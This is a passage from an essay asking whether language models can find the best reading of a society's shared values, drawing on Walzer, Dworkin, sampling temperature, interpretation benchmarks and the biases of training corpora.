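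The published reports on these four projects do not describe a test of this kind. Levine and colleagues propose a scientific counterpart that tests whether a period model can arrive at inventions and discoveries made after its cutoff. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Physicists could check such an answer against Einstein's equations, but a new criticism of slavery can't be checked that way.

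The comparisons in Chronologic could partly fill that gap. Historians could read a period model's criticism alongside real speeches and modern imitations, without knowing which was which, and judge which people of the time could have recognized as arguments from their own principles. Yakura and colleagues already have a way of prompting Talkie for moral verdicts and supporting reasons. The most useful verdicts to give historians would be those that contradict what most people wrote in 1930.

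## From the most common reading to the best reading

A verdict that contradicts what most people wrote in 1930 could be an insight into the tradition or a mistake, and counting opinions will not show which. Walzer denies that anyone could find the best interpretation of a morality by adding up what everybody thinks, as if it were "the product of a complicated piece of survey research". He compares the best interpretation to the best reading of a poem, which is the same kind of thing as other readings but more illuminating. The best reading may also be new, as when a reader notices a symbol that others had misunderstood and explains the whole poem again in light of it.

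### Better and worse readings

Walzer gives the majority some authority. He retells a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Eliezer, alone against his colleagues on a point of law, calls for miracles to prove him right. A carob tree rises into the air, a stream flows backward, and a voice from heaven declares that he is correct. Rabbi Joshua answers, "It is not in heaven," and the sages go on arguing. In a related commentary, God gives Moses 49 arguments that a thing is clean and 49 that it is unclean, and tells him to follow the majority. Walzer adds that this majority does not decide arbitrarily, because its members are looking for the best of the 98 arguments. A reading's share of a corpus is weaker evidence than such a vote, because many writers repeat a formula without weighing the arguments.

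Some legal scholars and American federal judges have used language models like surveys to find out how ordinary people understand the words of a law. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers with people's answers to similar questions and found at best a moderate correlation. A model may therefore be an unreliable guide even to the most common reading.

Walzer returns to Rawls's difference principle to suggest what makes a reading better. He says the best account of the principle would make it coherent with other American values, such as equal opportunity, political liberty and individualism, and connect it to a plausible view of incentives. People would still argue about which account was best, but they could easily rule out many bad ones.

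The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a more definite test in *Law's Empire* (1986). An interpretation has to *fit* the record, which means explaining most of it without dismissing large parts as mistakes. If several interpretations fit well enough, the best is the one that gives the record the strongest *justification*, by showing it in its best moral or artistic light. After reading only the opening of *A Christmas Carol*, a reader could take Scrooge to be either evil by nature or a good man corrupted by money. By near the end, the reader has to give up the first interpretation, because it can't explain Scrooge's change of heart.

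Dworkin's legal example is an English case about a mother who suffered severe shock when she saw her injured family in the hospital after a car crash. Earlier courts had compensated people for emotional injury suffered at the scene of an accident, so a rule against ever compensating it would not fit those decisions. But the decisions left open whether careless drivers must pay for all the emotional harm they could have foreseen, or only when the burden would not be wildly out of proportion to their fault. A judge has to choose between these rules on moral grounds.

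Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares judges with language models. Training data guide a model as precedent guides a judge, and where the data allow several answers, developers try to make the model choose by values such as fairness. The comparison is useful, but how well a reading fits precedent does not depend on how often the precedent is repeated. A hundred newspaper articles that restate a precedent do not make it more binding, but in pretraining each restatement adds to its influence on the model. Developers often remove exact copies, but paraphrases remain. A corpus usually contains far more commentary on a constitution than constitutional text, so a model practices predicting the usual comment much more than finding the reading that best explains the document. Justifying a reading is also difficult for a model, because it requires moral convictions, and much of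 what a model says about values comes from post-training.

Dworkin doubted that an interpreter could find shared meanings where people disagree. In his 1983 review of Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books, he disputed the claim that Americans regard medical care as something to distribute by need. Walzer had pointed to public programs such as Medicaid. Dworkin replied that the United States does not give the poor anything like the care that the middle classes buy, and that this is also evidence of what medicine means there. He concluded that a political theory needs general principles for judging traditions, because justice is "our critic not our mirror". Walzer replied in the same magazine that nobody can distribute goods to people without first understanding what the goods mean to them.

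Dworkin's objection is strong against an interpreter who only reports conventions, and it would be strong against a model that did the same. It is weaker against the Harvard lectures, where Walzer says that people can share a tradition without agreeing about it. Dworkin's own test makes a similar assumption, since judges in the hospital case could disagree about what the precedents required while all accepting them.

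### Making a secondary meaning primary

Walzer takes from Gramsci the idea that critics change a tradition from within by changing the relative weight of its elements, so that what was "secondary and subordinate" becomes the center of a new set of ideas. Later radicals could draw on broader senses of equality because the middle classes had needed them. The middle classes had told poorer people that everyone was a citizen and nobody was better than anybody else, and Walzer thinks some of them were sincere. The novelist Anatole France mocked the narrower sense of equality as guaranteeing everyone an equal right to sleep under the bridges of Paris.

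Dworkin's test helps show what such a critic has to do. The French revolutionaries abolished titles of nobility and addressed one another as "citizen", though equality before the law did not by itself require either. These facts support a broader reading, that equality means nobody has to live at another person's mercy. But the revolutionaries also declared property sacred, and their first constitution gave the vote only to men who paid enough tax. A critic who favors the broader reading has to explain this, perhaps as a betrayal of the revolution's own principles. Robespierre made that argument in 1791, saying the tax qualifications violated the Declaration of the Rights of Man.

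### Three readings of equality

Prediction instead favors the most common reading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 70 percent of a corpus's passages about equality, the word means equality before the law. In 25 percent it means an equal chance to compete for positions, and in 5 percent it means equal standing, so that nobody lives at another's mercy. Suppose also that a model has learned these shares exactly, and that the first word it writes after "Equality means" determines which reading follows.

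To produce an answer, a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature*, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the model's probability for option i and q_i is the adjusted probability. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities don't change, so plain sampling keeps the shares of the corpus. At 0.5 the program squares each probability, which gives 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, and then divides each square by their total, 0.555, so they sum to one. The middle column shows the results as percentages.

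| Reading | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality before the law | 70 | 88.3 | 53.6 |
| Equal chance to compete | 25 | 11.3 | 32.0 |
| Equal standing | 5 | 0.5 | 14.3 |

Someone who asked the question 20 times at a temperature of 1 would have a 64 percent chance of seeing equal standing at least once, but only a 9 percent chance at 0.5.

Caputo notes that the randomness in sampling allows something like creativity. Raising the temperature to 2 nearly triples the 5 percent share of the "equal standing" reading, but it would do the same for a misunderstanding that started at 5 percent, because temperature adjusts each reading's share based only on probability.

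Temperature also acts on wording, not on meaning. Suppose writers expressed equality before the law in 14 different ways, each with a 5 percent share, and the other two readings in one way each. At a temperature of 0.5, equality before the law would fall to 35 percent, and the equal chance to compete would rise to 62.5 percent just because writers always worded it the same way. Equal standing would still have only 2.5 percent.

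Post-training could change the order of the readings, because preference optimization shifts probability toward answers with higher rewards. With β at 1 in the earlier formula, equal standing would become more likely than equality before the law if its reward were more than 2.64 points higher. Whether it gets that reward depends on who or what assigns the rewards. If raters instead gave the most familiar reading one extra point, the three readings' shares would become about 86, 11 and 2 percent.

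Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view of sampling in *Computational Hermeneutics*. They argue that meaning depends on context, that several valid interpretations can coexist, and that interpretations naturally conflict. In their view, generative AI already does a kind of interpretation, and drawing tokens by probability preserves ambiguity instead of resolving it. Sampling does keep several readings possible, but a model that gives the equal-standing reading in one answer out of 20 has not weighed it against the others.

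The example covers only the model's default answers. If a user asks what radicals meant by equality, the probabilities will change because they depend on context. A user who has never heard of the minority reading can ask for all the readings in the record, with the best case for each. The model can then argue at length for a reading it would seldom have given unprompted. So a low share in its default answers doesn't mean the model failed to learn the reading. The model faces a harder task when the user asks which of the three arguments is best.

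### Poems and novels

Researchers have tested this kind of judgment most often in literature, with models that are old by late-2026 standards. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *KRISTEVA*, turned student essays from a college literature course into 1,331 multiple-choice questions about style, context and the relation between them. The best of 19 models answered 69.7 percent correctly, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Sui and colleagues report that experienced readers did better on ten of the 11 tasks, but they compared the best of three readers on each task with the best model. The readers' overall average was 65.6 percent, lower than the best model's score.

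One task was to pick the context that mattered most to a passage, which is close to the weighing a social critic has to do. The best models scored 35.7 percent on its 42 questions, barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and experienced human readers averaged 25.1 percent. Since those readers did worse than chance, the answer key probably reflects one student's opinion more than a judgment that good readers share.

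In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models a whole novel and a passage of published criticism with a quotation from the novel removed, and asked them to find the missing quotation. On 40 items, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25 and a human expert, who was one of the two researchers, found 22. The difference is too small to show which was better.

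Individual items are more informative. In one, a critic calls the villain of *The Scarlet Letter* melodramatic. Three leading models chose a description of his uneven shoulders. The expert considered it too but preferred the moment when horror twists across his face like a snake, because such exaggerated movement makes the scene melodramatic. The critic had quoted the passage the expert chose. In an item on *Frankenstein*, Gemini and the expert chose the same passage and gave sensible reasons, but the critic had quoted a different one. The test shows that a model can often find evidence for an interpretation, but a scholar had supplied the interpretation in every case.

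Interpretations written by models can also be good enough to help people. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 400 lay readers to interpret three poems. Some readers worked alone, some saw one interpretation by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some could open three. Two trained graders scored the readers' explanations from 1 to 5. Compared with readers who worked alone, those who saw one interpretation scored 0.87 points higher and those offered three scored 0.59 points higher. One of the poems was Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B", which critics have discussed for decades, so GPT-4o may have been repeating what they wrote.

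Offering several interpretations may not fix a narrow default, because readers who could open three did so only 45.6 percent of the time. Some found the extra interpretations discouraging. One reader avoided them after feeling that the AI was a threat and that the task was to outdo it.

In *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of published commentary by using 48 new poems. The six poets who wrote them scored GPT-4's interpretations on eight aspects, such as imagery and rhythm. Average scores ranged from 74 to 89 out of 100, depending on the aspect and the type of poem. GPT-4 also had to pick each poem's most poetic line. It chose the same line as the poet for 20 poems, a different line with some poetic quality for 25, and a line with none for three. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could interpret texts nobody had written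 about. But the poets were judging how well it recovered their intentions, and a reading could be better, in Walzer's sense, than the one the poet had in mind.

When other models scored the same interpretations, they were much more generous. In a follow-up with 40 of the poems, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Poller*, asked models to play the poet, using details of the poet's life and views. GPT-4's average fell from 93 to 90 and DeepSeek-R1's from 92 to 89, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 90 to 91 and Qwen2.5-Turbo's from 88 to 93. All four were still too generous compared with the poets, whose own average was 79. These averages don't show whether the models could tell the better interpretations from the worse ones, though, because a lenient scorer and a strict one may rank them in the same order.

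### Law and scripture

Legal experts have found models' reasoning less impressive than their style. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and judges marked their answers. The answers averaged 72 percent for factual correctness but scored below 40 percent for legal reasoning. The judges said that some answers, especially GPT-4.1's, could look professionally drafted to non-experts but contained basic errors of legal logic and procedure.

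Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, they gave it the facts and a list of the precedents the Court had cited, and asked it to reason about the case and predict the outcome. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the Court's in 22 cases. The Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed this, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the measure was proportionate. A prompt that spelled out these steps raised the average score for comprehensiveness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5.

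The better reasoning did not improve the predictions. GPT-5.4 predicted 17 of the 22 outcomes correctly with the detailed prompt and 18 without it. Always predicting that the state had violated the article would also have been right 17 times. Raina and colleagues do not treat this as a failure of reasoning, because a well-argued analysis can reach a different result from the Court's. They criticize the analyses for being shallow in substance, though complete in structure.

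Three other models graded the same analyses, and their scores agreed only weakly with the students'. *AppellateGen* (2026) found better agreement when four legal experts checked a model's grades on 50 cases. The correlation was 0.45 for consistency with the facts, 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. How reliably a model grades legal argument evidently depends on the task and the criterion.

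Scriptural interpretation has received less attention. *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (2026) reviews work on hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. It finds little on commentary or legal interpretation, and argues that models need to distinguish between the report itself, a commentator's paraphrase, the legal inference drawn from it, and the limits a particular school places on that inference. Gramsci's step depends on the same distinctions, because a critic who mistakes the usual interpretation for the text itself will not see that another reading is possible.

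*IslamicTurathBench* (2026) covers the Islamic scholarly tradition more broadly. To choose grader models, its developers had a reviewer with master's-level training in Islamic studies check five candidates on 20 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the reviewer's judgments, while others were too lenient with incomplete answers. One reviewer and 20 questions are too few for firm conclusions, but the same leniency appeared in the poetry studies.

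### Agreement and support

Many of these tests compare a model's reading with a reference, such as a court's judgment, a critic's quotation or a poet's intention, so a reading better than the reference could lose marks for departing from it. In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) propose to avoid this by measuring *interpretive depth*, which is how well a model explains an expression in context, supports its reading with evidence, considers alternatives and responds to criticism. Their main claim is that scholars can disagree with an interpretation and still recognize that it is well supported.

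One example comes from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city in the Book of Revelation. The streets she sees are ordinary, without the biblical gold and jewels. The comparison could suggest that she is close to death. It could also be gently comic, since it invites readers to imagine her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. The story supports both readings, and a reader can accept both.

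Hershcovich and colleagues propose that experts judge three things separately: whether a response contains errors such as invented evidence, how well it connects the evidence to its reading and addresses alternatives, and how plausible they find the reading. Experts could then rate the equal-standing reading of equality as well supported even if they preferred another. The proposal has no results yet, and it leaves open whether models repeatedly favor dominant readings.

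Hershcovich and colleagues also want experts to challenge a model's reading, because a model can become so compliant that it gives up a sound interpretation whenever someone objects. On equality, a historian could point out that the revolutionaries declared property sacred. A good interpreter might answer with Robespierre's attack on the tax qualification, or narrow the claim to political standing, whereas a compliant model would switch to the reading that equality had only ever meant equality before the law.

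## How the make-up of training text distorts the reading of shared meanings

A model can defend a minority reading of equality against a historian only if its corpus contains that reading and the evidence for it. Much of what a society believes never enters the corpus. People write down only some of their beliefs, and libraries and websites preserve only some of that writing. Developers then collect some of what is preserved, filter it, and repeat parts of it. Each step changes how often a meaning appears in the corpus.

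### What people say but do not write

People tend not to mention what their audience already knows, which researchers call reporting bias. In English text, "people murder" is more likely than "people breathe", because readers already know that people breathe. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that models trained on such text wrongly treated murder as more common than breathing.

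Kamath and colleagues measured the same habit of leaving details out in picture captions. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium mentions the game, not the number of people standing behind the field. Only about 0.1 percent of captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images, used spatial words such as "left of". Models trained on captioned images did badly at spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, and open models scored 54 points below people on average. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not produce these skills.

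These experiments concern pictures, but widely shared norms go unstated too. Norms differ from breathing in that people complain when somebody breaks them, so a corpus probably contains more about the norms that people often break than about those that nearly everyone keeps.

Some communities pass on most of their values through speech. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) reports that close-knit indigenous communities in India share their view of the world through storytelling, and that this knowledge is mostly oral. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, make a similar point about the Igbo, whose language has roughly 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. One of their questions is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts during a ritual of hospitality. A model trained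 on text can learn the answer only if someone wrote it down.

People may also speak one language and write another. Tagalog makes up about 0.010 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to build many training corpora. *M-GATE* (2026) attributes this to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. A family that argues about duty in Tagalog may post about it in English, or not at all.

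Fear keeps other opinions out of the record. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that a state can censor criticism and flood the record with its own words. Researchers can measure the state's share of the surviving text, though not how many complaints people made only at home. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such passages in 1.64 percent of all documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword.

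### What reaches the web and the crawl

As Hershcovich and colleagues note, a text from the past can enter a corpus only if it survived and somebody digitized it, and institutions usually digitize the works they already value first. The resulting corpus can be narrow. TypewriterLM's, for example, came almost entirely from one university's library.

Living languages can be nearly as scarce in training text. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) found very little Javanese on the platforms that supply most training text, although the language has more than 69 million speakers. It also reports that most training text comes from fewer than twenty of the world's 7,613 documented languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists Javanese, Tamil, Urdu, Telugu, Marathi and Swahili among the languages that each make up less than 0.1 percent of Common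 Crawl. Tamil literature is about two thousand years old, so a tradition with a small share of the web can still have a substantial body of writing.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, says its data has always been biased toward English. The approximate shares of its pages in the table come from *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), which used the July 2026 crawl, and from *M-GATE*.

| Language | Share of pages (%) |
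|---|---|
| English | 40.6 |
| Turkish | 1.3 |
| Czech | 1.15 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 |
| Korean | 0.84 |
| Persian | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.65 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.013 |
| Khmer | 0.009 |
| Maltese | 0.003 |

English pages outnumber Arabic ones by about 62 to 1 and Khmer ones by about 4,500 to 1. English also has a large lead in counts of websites. In August 2026, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5 percent, Spanish at 6.0 and German at 5.9.

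A language can have a small share of the training text and still have a large amount of text. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that Persian does not lack digital text, since it makes up 0.7 percent of such a large crawl. A model may therefore have enough Persian to learn how Iranians use a value word, and still favor an English speaker's meaning when nothing in the prompt points to Iran. The smallest languages, however, have too little text. According to *Infini-News* (2026), they have ten thousand to a million times fewer articles in Common Crawl's news collection than the largest languages, and in some months they have no publisher at all.

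Publishers also decide whether to let crawlers in. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, identified pages from state media, which include both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets whose content a government controls. Among state media pages in English crawls, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last steep rise began in late 2024, when independent outlets blocked crawlers and controlled ones mostly did not. These figures use a 2025 classification for every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent.

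State media of both kinds made up only 0.19 percent of all English pages in 2025, so this change hardly affects English as a whole. Their share is much larger in smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8 percent of pages) and Belarusian (7.8 percent). In both of these languages, controlled outlets published more than half of the state media pages.

### What filters keep

Developers discard much of the text that web crawls collect. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes a common method, in which developers train a small classifier to distinguish approved sources, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that resemble the approved ones. The survey warns that this may remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which evaluated 16 filters, found that African American Language was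 better represented in C4, a widely used English corpus, before filtering than after. If a group criticizes its society mainly in its own dialect, such a filter could remove the criticism and keep an encyclopedia's account of it.

Quality is also hard to judge in languages with fewer tools. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the development of an Arabic model, reports on three classifiers trained to find high-quality pages. Two had high accuracy on a sample of web text but identified none of the high-quality pages. When nearly every page in a sample is poor, a classifier can be right most of the time by rejecting everything.

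Other filters remove offensive text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, applied four of them to English sentences from Common Crawl. One was a list of sexual terms that developers had used to build C4. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, this list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the rate for ordinary text may differ. One sentence the students would have kept described how badly audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. A social critic would want such evidence when comparing a period's feminism with how people behaved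 at the time.

Losses at successive stages multiply. Suppose that 45 percent of a crawl comes from one group of sources and 1 percent from another, and that a filter keeps 20 percent of the larger group's pages and 5 percent of the smaller group's. The new ratio is

(45 × 0.20) / (1 × 0.05) = 9 / 0.05 = 180

The larger group started with 45 pages for every page of the smaller group and ended with 180. If a later step favored the larger group by another factor of two, the ratio would be 360 to 1, although no single step looks extreme.

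Developers can avoid this between languages by keeping the same fraction of each, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The filter still determines whose writing represents each language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested filters that kept 10 or 20 percent of a language's text. This left too little Arabic, so the researchers repeated it ten times at the 10 percent rate and five times at the 20 percent rate. In the example, repeating the smaller group's pages ten times would lower the ratio to 18 to 1, but the model would still be learning about that group from only a twentieth of its original pages.

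### Repetition, translation and post-training

Some of the text that passes the filters appears more than once. The state media collection that Li, Haider and colleagues assembled contains 118 million articles, but removing duplicates across the whole corpus would leave 58 million, so each article appears about twice on average.

Copies also spread beyond their source. Only 12 percent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state text came from a known government or news site. The documents from those sites made up about 0.2 percent of the Chinese corpus, close to the share that Li, Haider and colleagues found in a different corpus by counting pages from state outlets. Counting by publisher would miss most of the state text. In total, the matched documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1.

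Text translated into a language can contain little of its speakers' own thought. *M-GATE* notes that Maltese has very few web pages but good translated text, thanks to European Union investment. A model could learn correct Maltese from such text but little about how Maltese people argue with one another. Reusing a questionnaire in another culture causes a similar problem. Uzor and colleagues found that an existing cultural test asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

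Post-training then rewards some kinds of answer over others, and Zaghouani cites a 2024 finding that the datasets for training models to follow instructions were almost entirely in English. This may help explain why models' default answers to value surveys tend to be closest to those of people in the United States. Some developers also add a guardrail, a separate model that blocks text it classifies as unsafe. The students in Stranisci and colleagues' study would have kept 91.3 percent of the text that three guardrails flagged, so a meaning the model learned in pretraining may still not reach a user.

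### What one model associated with 110 cultures

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, December 2024) is the most detailed attempt to trace a model's picture of different cultures back to its corpus. Li, Goel and colleagues studied OLMo-7B, whose training data researchers can search. They gave it sentences to finish, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 continuations about food and 300 about clothing. They then used another model to pick out the items mentioned, which they call symbols.

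Their method, MEMOED, decides whether the model memorized a link between a symbol and a culture. It first looks for documents that could have taught the link, using the score

d = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures)

A document that mentions Japan eight times and other cultures four times scores 1, and one that mentions Japan three times and other cultures five times scores about −0.7. A document that scores zero or more counts as evidence if the culture and the symbol appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo-7B processes at once. A document that scores between −1 and 0 counts only if they appear within two sentences of each other. Documents with lower scores never count.

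MEMOED then divides the number of these documents by the number of all documents that contain the symbol. The symbol counts as memorized for a culture if that culture's ratio is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all cultures for which the model produced the symbol. If the model produced the symbol for five or fewer cultures, it counts as memorized for the culture with the highest ratio, provided that ratio exceeds 1/110. Biryani counted as memorized for India, but roast turkey did not qualify for any culture.

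The remaining symbols either appear for at least half of all cultures, belong to a different culture, or are vaguer versions of things the model had memorized. The percentages are average shares of the model's responses.

| Association | Example | Food (%) | Clothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Chicken or jeans, for almost anyone | 79.2 | 91.1 |
| Cross-culture | A kimono for a Korean neighbor | 11 | 4 |
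| Generalized | A "robe", derived from the kimono | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Memorized | Miso soup for a Japanese neighbor | 4.1 | 0.8 |

These averages understate what the model had learned. Of the 2,370 different foods it produced, 46 percent were memorized for some culture, as were 26 percent of the 1,002 items of clothing. But it usually gave the generic answer. Nearly all the generic clothing words were at least a thousand times more frequent in the corpus than the memorized ones.

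Cultures mentioned more often in the corpus had more memorized symbols. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorized food symbol, but only 45 had one for clothing. Memorized foods made up 42.2 percent of the responses about Mexico and none of those about Trinidad. When the model borrowed symbols, it mostly took them from cultures with more text and used them for cultures with less.

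Li, Goel and colleagues also asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which symbols were emblematic of their cultures. Their answers agreed fairly well with MEMOED, scoring 0.85 out of 1 for clothing and 0.67 for food. Some disagreements reflected well on the method. For example, the model had memorized business suits for Japan, which Japanese people do wear, although suits are not emblematic of Japanese culture.

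The method is less reliable when several cultures share something, because it is designed to identify a single culture that stands out. If two cultures were equally associated with a symbol and the others were not associated with it at all, neither would pass unless the model had produced the symbol for at least about 16 cultures. The hijab counted as memorized for Iran, so its appearance for Saudi Arabia counted as borrowing, although many Saudi women wear one. About 96 percent of the clothing responses for the United States were diffuse, even though the corpus mentions few cultures more often. Jeans may be so widespread that the method does not classify them as American.

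When Li, Goel and colleagues repeated two of their tests on a newer version of OLMo, the correlation between mentions and memorized symbols across ten cultures was 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing. Other research suggests that more mentions may not be enough. Zaghouani describes a 2025 study by Tarek Naous and Wei Xu, who found that models had particular trouble with Arabic names and terms that were frequent in the training data, because those words also had other meanings. The models handled Arab culture better in English than in Arabic.

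Food and clothing are also much easier to count than ideals. A model can link the kimono to Japan because the two words occur together, but it cannot learn what loyalty requires of a Japanese employee that way. The study is good evidence that frequent, generic associations crowd out specific ones, and this probably applies to value words too.

### Mistaking whose meaning it is

A critic needs to know who is speaking in a text as well as what they say. A model could mistake an outsider's description of a people for their own, or a government's statements for common belief. It could also give a local word the meaning it has in a dominant culture.

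The documents that linked the hijab to both Iran and Saudi Arabia may show how outsiders' descriptions enter training text. Their main topics included women, rights, government and politics. Many women who wear a hijab would first explain it by faith, modesty or habit, so a model that learned about it from English-language political writing could present a journalist's account as theirs. Language alone doesn't show who wrote a text. State media supply 7.0 percent of the Hausa pages in Li, Haider and colleagues' data, almost all of those from state outlets they class as independent. These outlets probably include foreign broadcasters such as the BBC, which employs Hausa journalists but chooses its stories within a London-based organization.

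A model can also give people an outsider's description of their own culture. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short English texts each, about a favorite food, a festival, a public figure and a request for leave. About half saw suggestions from an AI model as they typed. An Indian participant without AI wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. One with AI wrote about sweets, gifts, family gatherings and warmth, which could describe almost any holiday. Descriptions of biryani changed similarly, from the Malabar style with lemon pickle and date chutney to "rich flavors and spices".

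The AI suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 out of a maximum of 1. They moved Indian writing toward the Americans' natural style more than they moved American writing toward the Indians', though both effects were small. A classifier correctly identified each writer's country from the essay 90.6 percent of the time without AI and 83.5 percent with it. For the requests for leave, which mention no festivals or food, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60.0 percent. Corrected grammar did not explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors no more for Indians than for Americans.

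The model and the sample were limited, and the participants wrote more about tastes than values. But people publish text like this, and crawlers may collect it. A later model would then be trained on essays by Indians that contain the generic description of Diwali, and even a careful developer would take it for the writers' own description of their culture.

The evidence that models absorb official statements is better. Waight and colleagues further pretrained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favorable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched by topic and date, had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered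 yes, while the model trained on scripted articles answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report that nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries that each have a language of their own, models also described governments more favorably in the national language where the press was less free. The comparison between countries can't rule out that people who write in Chinese simply think better of their government than people who write in English do, but the difference between scripted and unscripted articles is harder to explain that way.

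Official text is still useful to a connected critic, because a state that calls itself a people's democracy, as China does, has professed an ideal. A model that had learned the phrase could raise the question of what power the people have over their leaders. It would be mistaken to treat the phrase as a report of how China is governed, or as proof that most Chinese people believe it.

Direct evidence for the third mistake is scarcer for value words. In a society where a family's honor depends mainly on how it treats guests, a critic could shame a rich household for turning away refugees. A model that took "honor" to mean personal integrity, as many English speakers do, could miss the accusation.

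The closest documented cases concern things more concrete than ideals. Zaghouani describes an earlier study by Naous and colleagues in which models too often completed Arabic sentences about food, drink and personal names with Western items. Together, the two findings about Arabic suggest a risk for common words with several meanings, such as "honor" and "freedom".

Uzor and colleagues built their Igbo test partly to catch this mistake. The wrong answers include Western defaults, generalizations about Africa, and customs of other ethnic groups. One question asks what makes a death good in traditional Igbo cosmology, where an English speaker might think of a painless one. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, answered 99.0 percent of the questions correctly in English but 46.1 percent in Igbo. These totals don't show which wrong answers it chose. The English score also overstates its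 knowledge, because when the models had to explain Igbo customs in their own words, native speakers found that most badly lacked cultural knowledge even in English.

### Local text, regional models and retrieval

The simplest remedy is to collect more text. In December 2024 Common Crawl started a project that invites speakers of other languages to help reduce the overrepresentation of English. But more web pages won't supply what people leave unstated. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that people hold much of their culture as embodied knowledge they cannot easily put into words. They recommend that developers choose one well-defined context at a time and work with social scientists to make its unspoken parts explicit.

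Some evidence supports asking people directly. Kamath and colleagues compared instructions for people captioning the same pictures and found that some produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as others. Training on captions collected to include these details improved the models. Developers could similarly ask members of a community to explain a custom to a stranger, which would draw out things they never tell one another. For communities that rely on speech, *Rethinking Indic AI* describes a system that transcribes recordings and lets people search them.

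Community collections can introduce their own bias. The Igbo test's native speakers removed or changed any item they could not agree on. That is sensible for a test where each question has one right answer, but a corpus built this way would omit the disputes that a critic's arguments come from.

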